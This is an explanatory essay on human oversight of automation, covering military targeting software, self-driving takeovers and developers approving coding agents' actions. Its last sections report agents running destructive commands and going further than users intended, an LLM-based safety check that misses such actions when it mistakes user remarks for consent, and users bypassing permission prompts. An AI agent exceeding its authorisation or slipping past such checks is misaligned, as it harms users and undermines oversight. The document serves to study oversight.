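A mistake in the first step can go unnoticed in all the others. On the first day of the war between the United States and Iran in 2026, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites satellite images showing that the building was part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound until it was walled off between 2013 and 2016. Whether a person or a program had proposed the target, an approver who had only a record from before the wall would see the school as part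 of a base, however carefully they read it. A recent image might have revealed the mistake.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot, an American air defence system, showed the same difficulty twenty years earlier. Its radar tracks aircraft and missiles, and its computer classifies them. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if the operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless the operator stops it.

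The engineering psychologist John Hawley worked on the Patriot for the US Army for decades. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he writes that the logic of the Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot had to work much lower, in skies full of friendly aircraft. The army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but came to rely on it after using it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

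On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning to base and killed both men aboard. The battery crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the computer's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered models worldwide rather than those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent. If the battery crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft.

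The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The Tornado did not reply, most likely because of a power failure that its cockpit instruments did not show. The computer had already used the missing reply in classifying the target, so it gave the crew no independent evidence. The crew had not loaded a second set of codes that all coalition aircraft used. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider air picture either.

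Commanders then left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before anything fired. About a week and a half later, radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them, and did not understand that with the batteries in automatic mode this order would allow them to fire. A Patriot missile flew towards the false target, picked up a US Navy F-18 with its own seeker and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

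The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, wrote the official US review. It judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because batteries had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of the missiles did any damage. But it criticised the identification equipment, the poor sharing of information between air defence systems, and a largely automatic operating mode that suited heavy missile attacks better than this war. The board recommended more operator involvement and control.

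The board's figures also show why the system was so easy to trust. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriots shot down two aircraft, or one for every 20,500 sorties. But Hawley counts eleven engagements in all, two of which hit friendly aircraft. His count is much more relevant to a crew deciding whether to fire, because it covers what happened when the system reported a target. Real missiles were so rare that, even at a tiny rate, false alarms made up a large share of all alarms.

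According to an army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had faded. The army had also taught crews to trust the system and drilled them in set procedures. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice, even if somebody sits at the controls.

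Giving the Patriot crew more control would have helped the Tornado crew only if it had come with better information or more time. The Patriot crew could not have rewritten the classification criteria in the one minute they had. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military accidents, therefore treats the shootdowns partly as failures of software development and purchasing. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service.

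### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the army had used a machine-learning program called Lavender to mark suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, by their reporter Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine, describes the program, which rated more than two million people in Gaza by how likely each was to belong to an armed wing. The army then set a threshold and treated anyone who scored above it as a member.

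Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), an extract from the investigation, says that officers had sweeping approval to adopt the lists early in the war. They did not have to examine the underlying intelligence or find out why the program had marked someone. One source said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was a man.

The investigation also reported that the army knew the program was wrong in about 10% of cases. According to Ynetnews, the army approved wide use after an intelligence unit checked a random sample and put the accuracy at 90%. The 10% must refer to people on the list rather than to everyone the program rated, because a tenth of Gaza's population would be over 200,000 people. On a list of 37,000, it would mean about 3,700 people wrongly marked, though the army did not necessarily attack all of them.

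A quick check that the target is a man would catch few of the people the software wrongly lists as members of an armed group. Suppose 100 names include ten such mistakes, nine of them men. The check would remove one and leave nine. It confirms the target's sex, which is easy to see, but the commander needs to know whether he belongs to an armed group.

Whoever sets the threshold makes a larger decision than the officer who approves a name, and can make it without reviewing any individual case. Suppose the 10,000 people with the highest ratings include 500 mistakes, and the next 10,000 include 4,000. Lowering the threshold to include the second group doubles the list but multiplies the mistakes by nine.

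The error rate also omits harm to people near the target. Abraham's sources said the army allowed the deaths of up to 20 civilians in an attack on a suspected junior militant, and that another program alerted officers when a targeted man came home. An officer could identify the man correctly and still kill his family. Here, too, the army had settled by general rule much of what an officer might otherwise have weighed in each case.

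The Israeli military (IDF) rejected this account in a statement to The Guardian. It said it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It said the newspaper's "system" was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. According to the IDF, its directives required analysts to verify each target independently and commanders to assess each strike's military advantage and expected civilian harm individually.

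The military's and the sources' accounts directly contradict each other in part, since a program that rates how likely people are to belong to a militant group does predict who is a militant. The rest may be compatible, because the military described what its directives required, while the sources described what they did. An officer can spend 20 seconds on a target and still meet a requirement to verify it if nobody says what verification involves. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the military does not seem to deny using technology to produce targets on a large scale.

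The investigation relies on anonymous officers. Abraham says he usually wants at least three sources for a claim that rests only on testimony, but several officers from the same unit could all be generalising from the same few months. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, argues that the military used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but acknowledges that nobody can fully check the claims without access to the systems. There is better evidence that hasty reviews happened than for any figure on how common they were.

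### The arithmetic of review

The time for review depends on three quantities:

hours of review per day = proposals per day × minutes per proposal / 60

Another Israeli system, Habsora ("the Gospel"), proposes buildings and other sites as targets. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* puts its output at up to 100 targets a day. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets by mid-December 2023, an average of over 300 a day, though people rather than software may have proposed many of them. The table uses both rates and assumes that each reviewer works an eight-hour shift without a break.

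| Time per proposal | Reviewers for 100 a day | Reviewers for 300 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 1 | 1 |
| 5 minutes | 2 | 4 |
| 30 minutes | 7 | 19 |
| 2 hours | 25 | 75 |

An officer who spends 20 seconds on each proposal could review 300 in 100 minutes. If each review takes two hours, an army would need 75 people to finish the same list in an eight-hour day, and more if they take breaks or if several people must agree on each proposal. When software doubles the number of proposals, the army has to double the staff, halve the time spent on each proposal, or leave half of them unread.

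A shortage of staff does not fully explain the 20-second reviews. Twenty officers could have spent ten minutes on each of the 37,000 people on the Lavender list in 39 working days, though even ten minutes might be too short to read a man's file, particularly if his membership is in doubt. Arab News quotes a source who said that superiors shouted at the officers to bring more targets. If the accounts are accurate, the reviews were short at least as much because of what commanders demanded and allowed as because of how few people were available.

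### Maven

The main American system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up to find objects in drone video and other images. Maven now also combines the results with other intelligence on one screen, using software from Palantir. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, draws on a book by Katrina Manson to show that American forces were using Maven in Iraq, Syria and Somalia from December 2017.

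In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. They aimed most of their surveillance at the compound. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopter fire killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

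Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but it could not determine who was inside or where they were going. The detection reached a commander in the middle of a raid, when an unexpected vehicle looked most like a threat. Without Maven, the commander might never have known there was a vehicle to attack. Software that helps commanders detect more can therefore lead to more attacks on the wrong people if nobody has time to work out what the detections mean.

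Shabibi also reports that civilian harm rose when Maven came into use in Somalia, and finds no evidence that it made strikes safer. These findings count against confident claims that AI has already reduced harm, but they don't show that Maven caused the increase. More frequent strikes, looser rules or better recording of deaths could also explain it. The number of strikes involving Maven is still classified.

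### Weapons that finish an attack alone

People still carry out the attack when they use Maven, but some drones in Ukraine complete the last part of an attack themselves, because jamming often cuts the pilot's link to the drone near the target. In the simplest arrangement, the pilot marks a vehicle on the video and the drone keeps steering towards that image after the link fails. Bode cites reports that Ukrainian forces use munitions that strike without human approval in this final stage.

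How much of the decision this takes away from the pilot depends on what the drone does when it loses the image. If it can only continue towards the marked vehicle or crash, a person has chosen the target. If it can search for another vehicle that looks similar, the person has chosen a type of target and an area, and the drone selects which vehicle to hit.

Even the first kind takes away the chance to reconsider. A drone flying at 25 metres per second that loses its link 500 metres from the target flies for another 20 seconds. A Reaper operator could use those seconds to steer the missile away from a child who walked into view, but the Ukrainian pilot, without a link, can't. With an ordinary drone, though, the attack would have failed when the link dropped, and somebody might have had to go closer to try again.

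### The case for delegation

Missile defence is the most convincing argument for letting machines act. A missile that appears 30 kilometres from a ship and flies at 300 metres per second arrives in 100 seconds, and a mass attack leaves only a fraction of that for each missile. Although Hawley criticises the Patriot, he thinks such attacks require a high level of automation because people approving every shot would be overwhelmed. After the F-18 shootdown, the US Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific permission. No more ballistic missiles came, but Hawley believes the batteries could not have stopped many under that rule.

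This argument is weaker when the target is a man at home. He may leave, but he isn't about to hit anyone in 100 seconds, and much of the hurry comes from the attacker's plans. *Conscientious Centaurs* (Alexander, 2025) lists other reasons for autonomy, including cheaper weapons, less danger to troops and resistance to electronic attack. Those reasons favour a weapon that can fly without a communications link, but they do little to justify a short review before launch.

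Supporters also expect machines to make fewer mistakes from fear, exhaustion or anger. A source quoted by Arab News placed more trust in the software than in a grieving soldier: "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." But the people who set the software's threshold, decided how many bystanders could die and approved the names had suffered the same losses as everyone else. The remark also suggests that the software made killing feel easier, which would be an advantage only if the targets were correct.

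Autonomous weapons might also spare soldiers some distress. Alexander doubts this, arguing that people may feel responsible for what an autonomous weapon does under their command, much as an officer feels responsible for troops. His argument is theoretical, and there are few operators of such weapons to test it on.

### When approval becomes a formality

Another of the Lavender sources said he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Bode argues that a human in the loop can, in this way, make a process look controlled without affecting its results. Automation bias adds to the danger, since people under stress defer more readily to machines. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses made a similar point to the US Congress in September 2026.

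Which proposals officers reject is more informative than how many, because they may reject very few either because the software is excellent or because they aren't checking. Suppose 1,000 proposals include 100 mistakes, and reviewers reject 20. If they chose at random, they would catch about two of the mistakes. If they catch 18, they clearly know what to look for, but their review is still close to a formality, because 82 mistakes get through and the error rate among approved proposals falls only from 10% to 8.4%.

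An army could test its reviewers by mixing false proposals into the real ones and blocking the false ones further down the chain so that nobody could act on them. It could vary the time per proposal to see how many more false ones reviewers catch in 10 minutes than in 20 seconds. If the extra time made no difference, the reviewers would need better information or training rather than more staff to share the work. The army could also log which records reviewers opened, to help explain the result.

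To find out whether the software itself reduces harm, investigators must compare civilian deaths per strike with and without it, under the same rules and against similar targets. They must also follow up rejected proposals, because a reviewer who rejected everything would never approve a mistake but would let real attackers go. Outside groups can sometimes establish who died in a strike, but the armed forces hold the records of what the approving officer saw and for how long.

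## Can a human take over from a self-driving car in time?

When an automated car is heading for an obstacle, its speed and distance from the obstacle limit how much time the driver has, whereas an officer who spends 20 seconds on a proposed target could often take longer if commanders allowed it. Some companies rely on a driver who stays ready to take over. Others remove the driver and have the car signal a remote assistant for help when it gets stuck.

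### From the driving seat to a remote centre

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5. The overseer's job changes most between levels 2 and 4.

| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | Watches the road all the time and steps in without a request |
| 3 | Drives and watches the road under certain conditions | May do other things, but must take over when the car asks |
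| 4 | Drives within a set area or set conditions, and stops safely if something fails | Has no duty to take over; a remote assistant may answer the car's questions |

An automation level describes what the finished product should do, so it can be misleading for a car under development. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, classifies the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 as level 3. The NTSB thought that Uber was aiming for level 4. But the person in the driving seat had the duties of a level 2 driver, because she had to watch the road the whole time and intervene on her own initiative.

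### How long a takeover takes

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the car's request, or from the event that calls for action, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average times for different groups and conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. In the slowest case, the car gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry.

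Holding a device such as a phone added an average of 1.33 seconds to takeover time, while a visual task that left the hands free added only 0.29 seconds, perhaps because putting something down takes longer than looking up. In a few studies, people responded 1.41 seconds faster to a sound or a vibration than to a purely visual request. Age had no consistent effect.

People also took 1.35 seconds longer to respond when the car gave them more time. Takeover time therefore partly reflects how urgent the situation seems, so a driver who responds slowly may have been able to respond faster.

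In experiments, drivers were one second faster the second time they had to take over. This makes the results hard to apply to ordinary driving, where someone might go for months without being asked to take over. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, cites 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers, which took an average of 1.14 seconds. But people who test cars for manufacturers are probably trained and expecting trouble, so this doesn't show that ordinary drivers are quicker on real roads.

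### Touching the controls and driving well

Drivers put their hands back on the wheel almost by reflex, and the time this takes hardly varies between situations. Liang and colleagues therefore measure the time until the driver's first conscious input, which researchers commonly define as turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. This input marks only the start of manual driving, and a driver could steer within a second of the request but move straight into an occupied lane.

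*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) likewise treats takeover time as an incomplete measure of safety, because mental load and understanding of the situation affect how well a driver takes over. Researchers also measure how sharply drivers steer and brake and how much room they leave around the obstacle. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, young drivers took over in 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. A phone conversation added less than 0.4 seconds at any traffic density. The difference suggests that drivers spend much of the delay working out what other vehicles are doing.

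More warning helps only up to a point. When drivers have very little time, they tend to respond quickly but overreact. When the request comes very early, they may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues propose that the car should predict how long its driver will need and then add a margin. This would work only if the car could recognise slow drivers, and we can learn little about them from averages. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that some individuals could have taken much longer than their group's average, and that collisions happen in these unusual cases.

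At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a car covers 90 metres in three seconds. If the driver then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs another 64 metres to stop.

| Time | What it represents | Distance at 30 metres a second |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 seconds | Overall average in Zhang and colleagues' analysis | 82 m |
| 3.6 seconds | Average for people holding a device | 108 m |
| 7 seconds | Minimum warning for a fully distracted driver, according to an earlier review | 210 m |
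| 10 seconds | Warning that another review considered adequate | 300 m |
| 25.7 seconds | Slowest takeover in a study without urgency | 771 m |

A car has to recognise a stationary obstacle from 210 metres away to give seven seconds' warning at this speed. The long-range radar on Uber's 2018 test car reached 180 metres, and its laser scanner a little over 100. Uber limited the car to 45 mph, about 20 metres a second, at which it would travel 140 metres in seven seconds. A car can give plenty of notice before it leaves the area it has mapped, but it often can't for a pedestrian, and it gives no warning at all if it fails to detect the problem.

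### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, with Rafaela Vasquez in the driver's seat. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

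| Seconds before impact | What the software took Herzberg for | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Detected her for the first time, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Predicted that she would stay still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Predicted that she would stay still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Predicted that she would travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Switched between these two predictions |
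| 2.6 | Bicycle | Predicted that she would stay still, then that she would travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Found her partly in the car's lane and planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Recognised an emergency and held back from braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object with no history of movement. Its designers had also not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. As a result, the car tracked her for more than four seconds without predicting that she would walk in front of it.

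By the time the car recognised the emergency, it could have avoided Herzberg only by braking harder than Uber allowed. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before braking in such emergencies, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. Uber expected the operator to act during the pause, but the car didn't alert her when the pause began. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision altogether. By then it couldn't, so the car sounded its alert a fifth of a second before impact and hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

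### Where the operator was looking

While the car was moving, Vasquez spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where the NTSB concluded that she had put her own phone. Records show that her account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. On the same road one lap earlier, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. She started to turn the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked only after it.

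Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed no input from her at that time. Her lawyers later said that she had been reading work messages on a company phone on her knee while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Which phone she was looking at affects how much blame she deserves, but on either account her eyes were off the road for about five of the last six seconds.

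The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. That estimate seems reasonable but not certain. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' studies who had no other task took an average of 2.46 seconds, and most studies gave them a request to take over, while the operator in Tempe would have had to spot the danger without one.

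The NTSB calls Vasquez's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Complacency can't be the whole explanation, because she took out the phone and put it in the console about 15 minutes before the drive began. But she had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's cars had covered it about 50,000 times, so she had some reason to expect an uneventful trip. The automation also made it possible to look away for so long, since someone steering by hand would soon have drifted out of the lane.

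### The company's part and the prosecution

The Volvo came with collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber's setup switched both off while Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its systems switched on, using 20 variations of how Herzberg might have walked. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but when a British test centre repeated the scenario with a real car and a dummy, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

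About five months before the crash, Uber also reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one so that it could run more cars. The second person had recorded unusual events and could have noticed a hazard or seen that the operator was watching television. A camera faced the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. The checks they did make between April 2017 and February 2018, before the crash, caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones, and Uber dismissed nine of them.

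The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It found that Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency contributed. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, which may have resulted from drug-impaired judgement. The agency investigates to prevent accidents and doesn't assign legal blame.

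Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. They brought no criminal charges against Uber, which had quickly settled with Herzberg's family. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her offence was an undesignated felony, which the court could reclassify as a misdemeanour once she completed probation.

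The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez's only job was to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer replied that a crash was bound to happen once Uber put operators in the cars alone, NHPR reports. Both can be right, because Vasquez could have watched the road and Uber could have foreseen that at least one of its 254 operators in Tempe would not.

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two people in each car and a camera system that alerted the operator, and later a supervisor, when the operator looked away for several seconds. It also left Volvo's safety systems on and removed the one-second pause. In Uber's simulation of the crash, its newer software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact, so the operator would not have needed to intervene.

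### Advice from a remote assistant

A level 4 robotaxi has no driver who could become complacent, but it still sometimes depends on people. When the car can't proceed or can't reliably determine how to, it sends pictures and sometimes sound to a remote assistant, who replies with guidance, an approval or a clarification. Waymo says its assistants don't continuously watch the cars' camera feeds.

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies about the staff who assist their self-driving cars remotely. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, published by his office, summarises their answers. Six said, in effect, that their staff only advise the cars. Tesla said its staff can also take control and drive a car at up to 10 mph. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), Waymo has a separate team in the United States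 for crashes and other incidents, and only this team can move a stopped car.

Signal delay is more dangerous in remote driving than in remote assistance. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels about 9 metres at 67 mph, or 1.3 metres at Tesla's limit of 10 mph. The companies that gave figures reported average one-way delays of about 100 to 300 milliseconds. Waymo reported 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

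Remote assistance has no comparable limit. If a car has already stopped, a half-second round trip for a message to the Philippines makes little difference unless the scene changes in that time. The assistant will usually take longer than that to understand the picture. Several companies said that their cars would move to a safe state, typically by pulling over, if they lost contact. This is sensible if the car can find somewhere safe to stop on its own. According to the NTSB, when a Waymo car hit a pupil in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, it braked to a halt in the traffic lane. An assistant in Michigan called the emergency number and later directed the car to the kerb.

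### How many assistants, and where?

Waymo (2026) said that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43 cars. They work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. Whether 43 cars are too many for one assistant depends on how often cars need help and how many need it at once. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies told Senator Markey how often their assistants step in.

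Waymo's other figures put an upper limit on how much human attention each ride can get. Seventy assistants on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and the fleet provides over 400,000 rides a week. Even if the assistants never paused, they could spend an average of only about 1 minute 45 seconds on each ride. That is too little time to supervise most of every journey, though they could still answer a brief question on each one.

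About half of Waymo's assistants work abroad, and they need a local driving licence but not an American one. Markey's office calls this a safety risk because road rules differ. Waymo says it vets all its assistants and trains them in local rules. Neither side has published separate error rates for assistants abroad and in the United States, which would be the most useful evidence. The best-documented wrong answer, about the school bus in Austin, came from an assistant in Michigan.

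### Who has the final say?

All seven companies told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. A car can overrule an assistant who tells it to drive into a wall that it detects, but it is much less able to catch an error about whatever it needs help with. In the Austin case, the car requested help because it couldn't reliably interpret the school bus's signals, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer.

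Markey's office asked whether a slow connection might have misled the assistant. That was probably not the main reason, because the stop arms were still out when the car drove past, well after any ordinary delay. A poor camera angle, a hurried reading or a badly worded question could each explain the mistake. Other traffic may also have influenced the assistant, since the NTSB found that four other vehicles had passed the bus by the time the assistant answered.

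This was one of a series of cases, and people may not have contributed to the others. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened its inquiry after a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta in September 2025 (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*). By Waymo's December recall, Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passings that school year (The Star, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, 2026). The NTSB is also investigating a case from 25 March 2026 (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*).

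### Is it safer to remove the driver?

Koopman (2026) argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the important question is whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. Crash records can help answer it, because they include the effects of both good and bad advice.

Waymo's cars drive over four million miles a week, or about 200 million a year. Road crashes in the United States kill a little over one person per 100 million miles, so ordinary traffic covering the same distance would produce two or three deaths a year. That is too few to compare fatal crash rates firmly after a year or two. Injuries are much more common, and Waymo's own researchers have published comparisons in which its driverless cars had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas.

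This evidence favours driverless cars, but it only compares them with people who drive by hand. Comparing them with people who supervise automation or wait for a takeover request would require data from level 2, 3 and 4 cars on similar roads. The results also may not hold as the fleet expands. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars in 15 cities meeting situations for which they have no set response.

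Crash counts also miss dangerous behaviour that happens to hurt nobody. The January school bus incident added nothing to the crash statistics. Uber's record also looked reassuring before Tempe. Its self-driving test cars had been involved in 37 crashes and incidents in the previous 18 months, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber. That record didn't show that the software couldn't anticipate a person crossing away from a crosswalk.

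The case against relying on a takeover in emergencies is strong even without the missing comparison. A driver who needs two or three seconds can't prevent a crash if the car detects its mistake only 1.2 seconds before impact, and a remote assistant would be slower. The car has to be able to brake by itself. People are more useful when the car has stopped and there is time to think, as there was in Austin. Nobody was in the car, and asking a second assistant before driving on would probably have delayed the car by less than a minute.

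## What do people check when they approve a software agent's actions?

A software agent can usually wait a few minutes for an answer to a permission prompt, so the developer has time to read the command, open the files it would change and ask what the command is for. But developers approve nearly every request, and many have turned off the prompts.

### Where a person can step in

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug on a shop's payment page. The agent reads files, runs a command, uses the output to choose its next step, and repeats this until the page works or it gives up. The developer can influence the work at five points.

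| Point | What the developer can do | What the developer may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Set limits before the work starts, such as a list of files the agent must not delete | Situations that the instructions don't cover |
| Plan | Accept, change or reject the steps the agent proposes | Later departures from the plan |
| Permission prompt | Allow or refuse one action | Effects that the command's text doesn't show |
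| Live monitoring | Watch the agent's log and interrupt | Steps that pass too quickly to read |
| Final review | Read the changed code and test it | Actions that left no trace in the code |

A final review can miss harmful actions because agents do more than write code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) points out that a command can delete data and a file read can expose a password without leaving any sign in the finished program.

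For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they oversee agents. The developers put most of their effort into planning and final review, and rarely watched an agent at work. They tended to break large jobs into small ones that finished quickly, which left little to watch. One found that correcting an agent halfway through didn't get it back on track, so it was easier to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

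Twelve of the 17 developers interviewed worked for the same company as the researchers. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when agents worked on shorter tasks, and live monitoring may have become more common since. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers in August and September 2026, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. But a developer who glances at the screen now and then and occasionally stops the agent could truthfully give either account.

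### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them. It had earlier reported an approval rate of 93% for prompts.

The 97% approval rate is weaker evidence of inattention than it looks. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who refuses every dangerous command and nothing else will approve 99.9%. Real users refuse 3%, thirty times as many as that reviewer would, so on that assumption most of their refusals are for other reasons. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they intervened, the most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). A risky or destructive command was a reason for 34%.

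A plan is a good place to raise most of these objections because it describes the whole task in ordinary language before the agent has spent an hour on it. There is often more than one sensible way to proceed, so a developer may reject a plan just to change one step. The 39% therefore suggests that people think about plans, but it doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step in one.

The approval rate also leaves out the prompts that users have switched off. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether.

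### The planted commands

In Anthropic's experiment, 1,053 paid testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands that the experimenters had planted. Anthropic put the same commands through an automated check, a separate program that uses a language model to block actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. The check stopped 937 of them, or 89%.

Adding a person to the check would have helped very little. The check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked 6 that the check allowed. Both blocked another 137, and neither blocked the remaining 110. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The testers caught only about 5% of the commands that the check missed, which suggests that these were harder for people to catch too, though six cases are too few to be sure.

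Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Research on vigilance and complacency would predict this decline. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code at risk. Developers might look harder at a command that could destroy a month of their own work, so the 13.6% detection rate may well be too low for them. But the testers were professionals who knew that someone was evaluating them, and the commands were clearly dangerous. Developers' detection rate would also have to be more than six times as high to match the check. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result because it was about to make the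 check the default in its product, so an independent replication would be valuable.

The check is less reliable when the danger depends on what the user wanted. In Anthropic's test, an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than an employee intended. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a request to tidy up proposed changes does not authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic warned that the check was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

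### The comparison in real use

Anthropic also compared the two arrangements in real use. It had a language model rate how much harm was done in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and whether the user had asked for it. Of these sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. "Serious" meant at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database.

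Users weren't randomly assigned to the two arrangements, so those who chose the automated check may have been more experienced or may have used it for safer work. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged sessions with the automated check three times as often as manual sessions, serious harm would have been more common with the automated check overall (3 × 2.4 = 7.2, against 6.3). Some manual sessions may also have run under users' own broad rules, in which case no person saw the harmful command. The comparison is consistent with the experiment but adds only modest support.

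### A year of prompts

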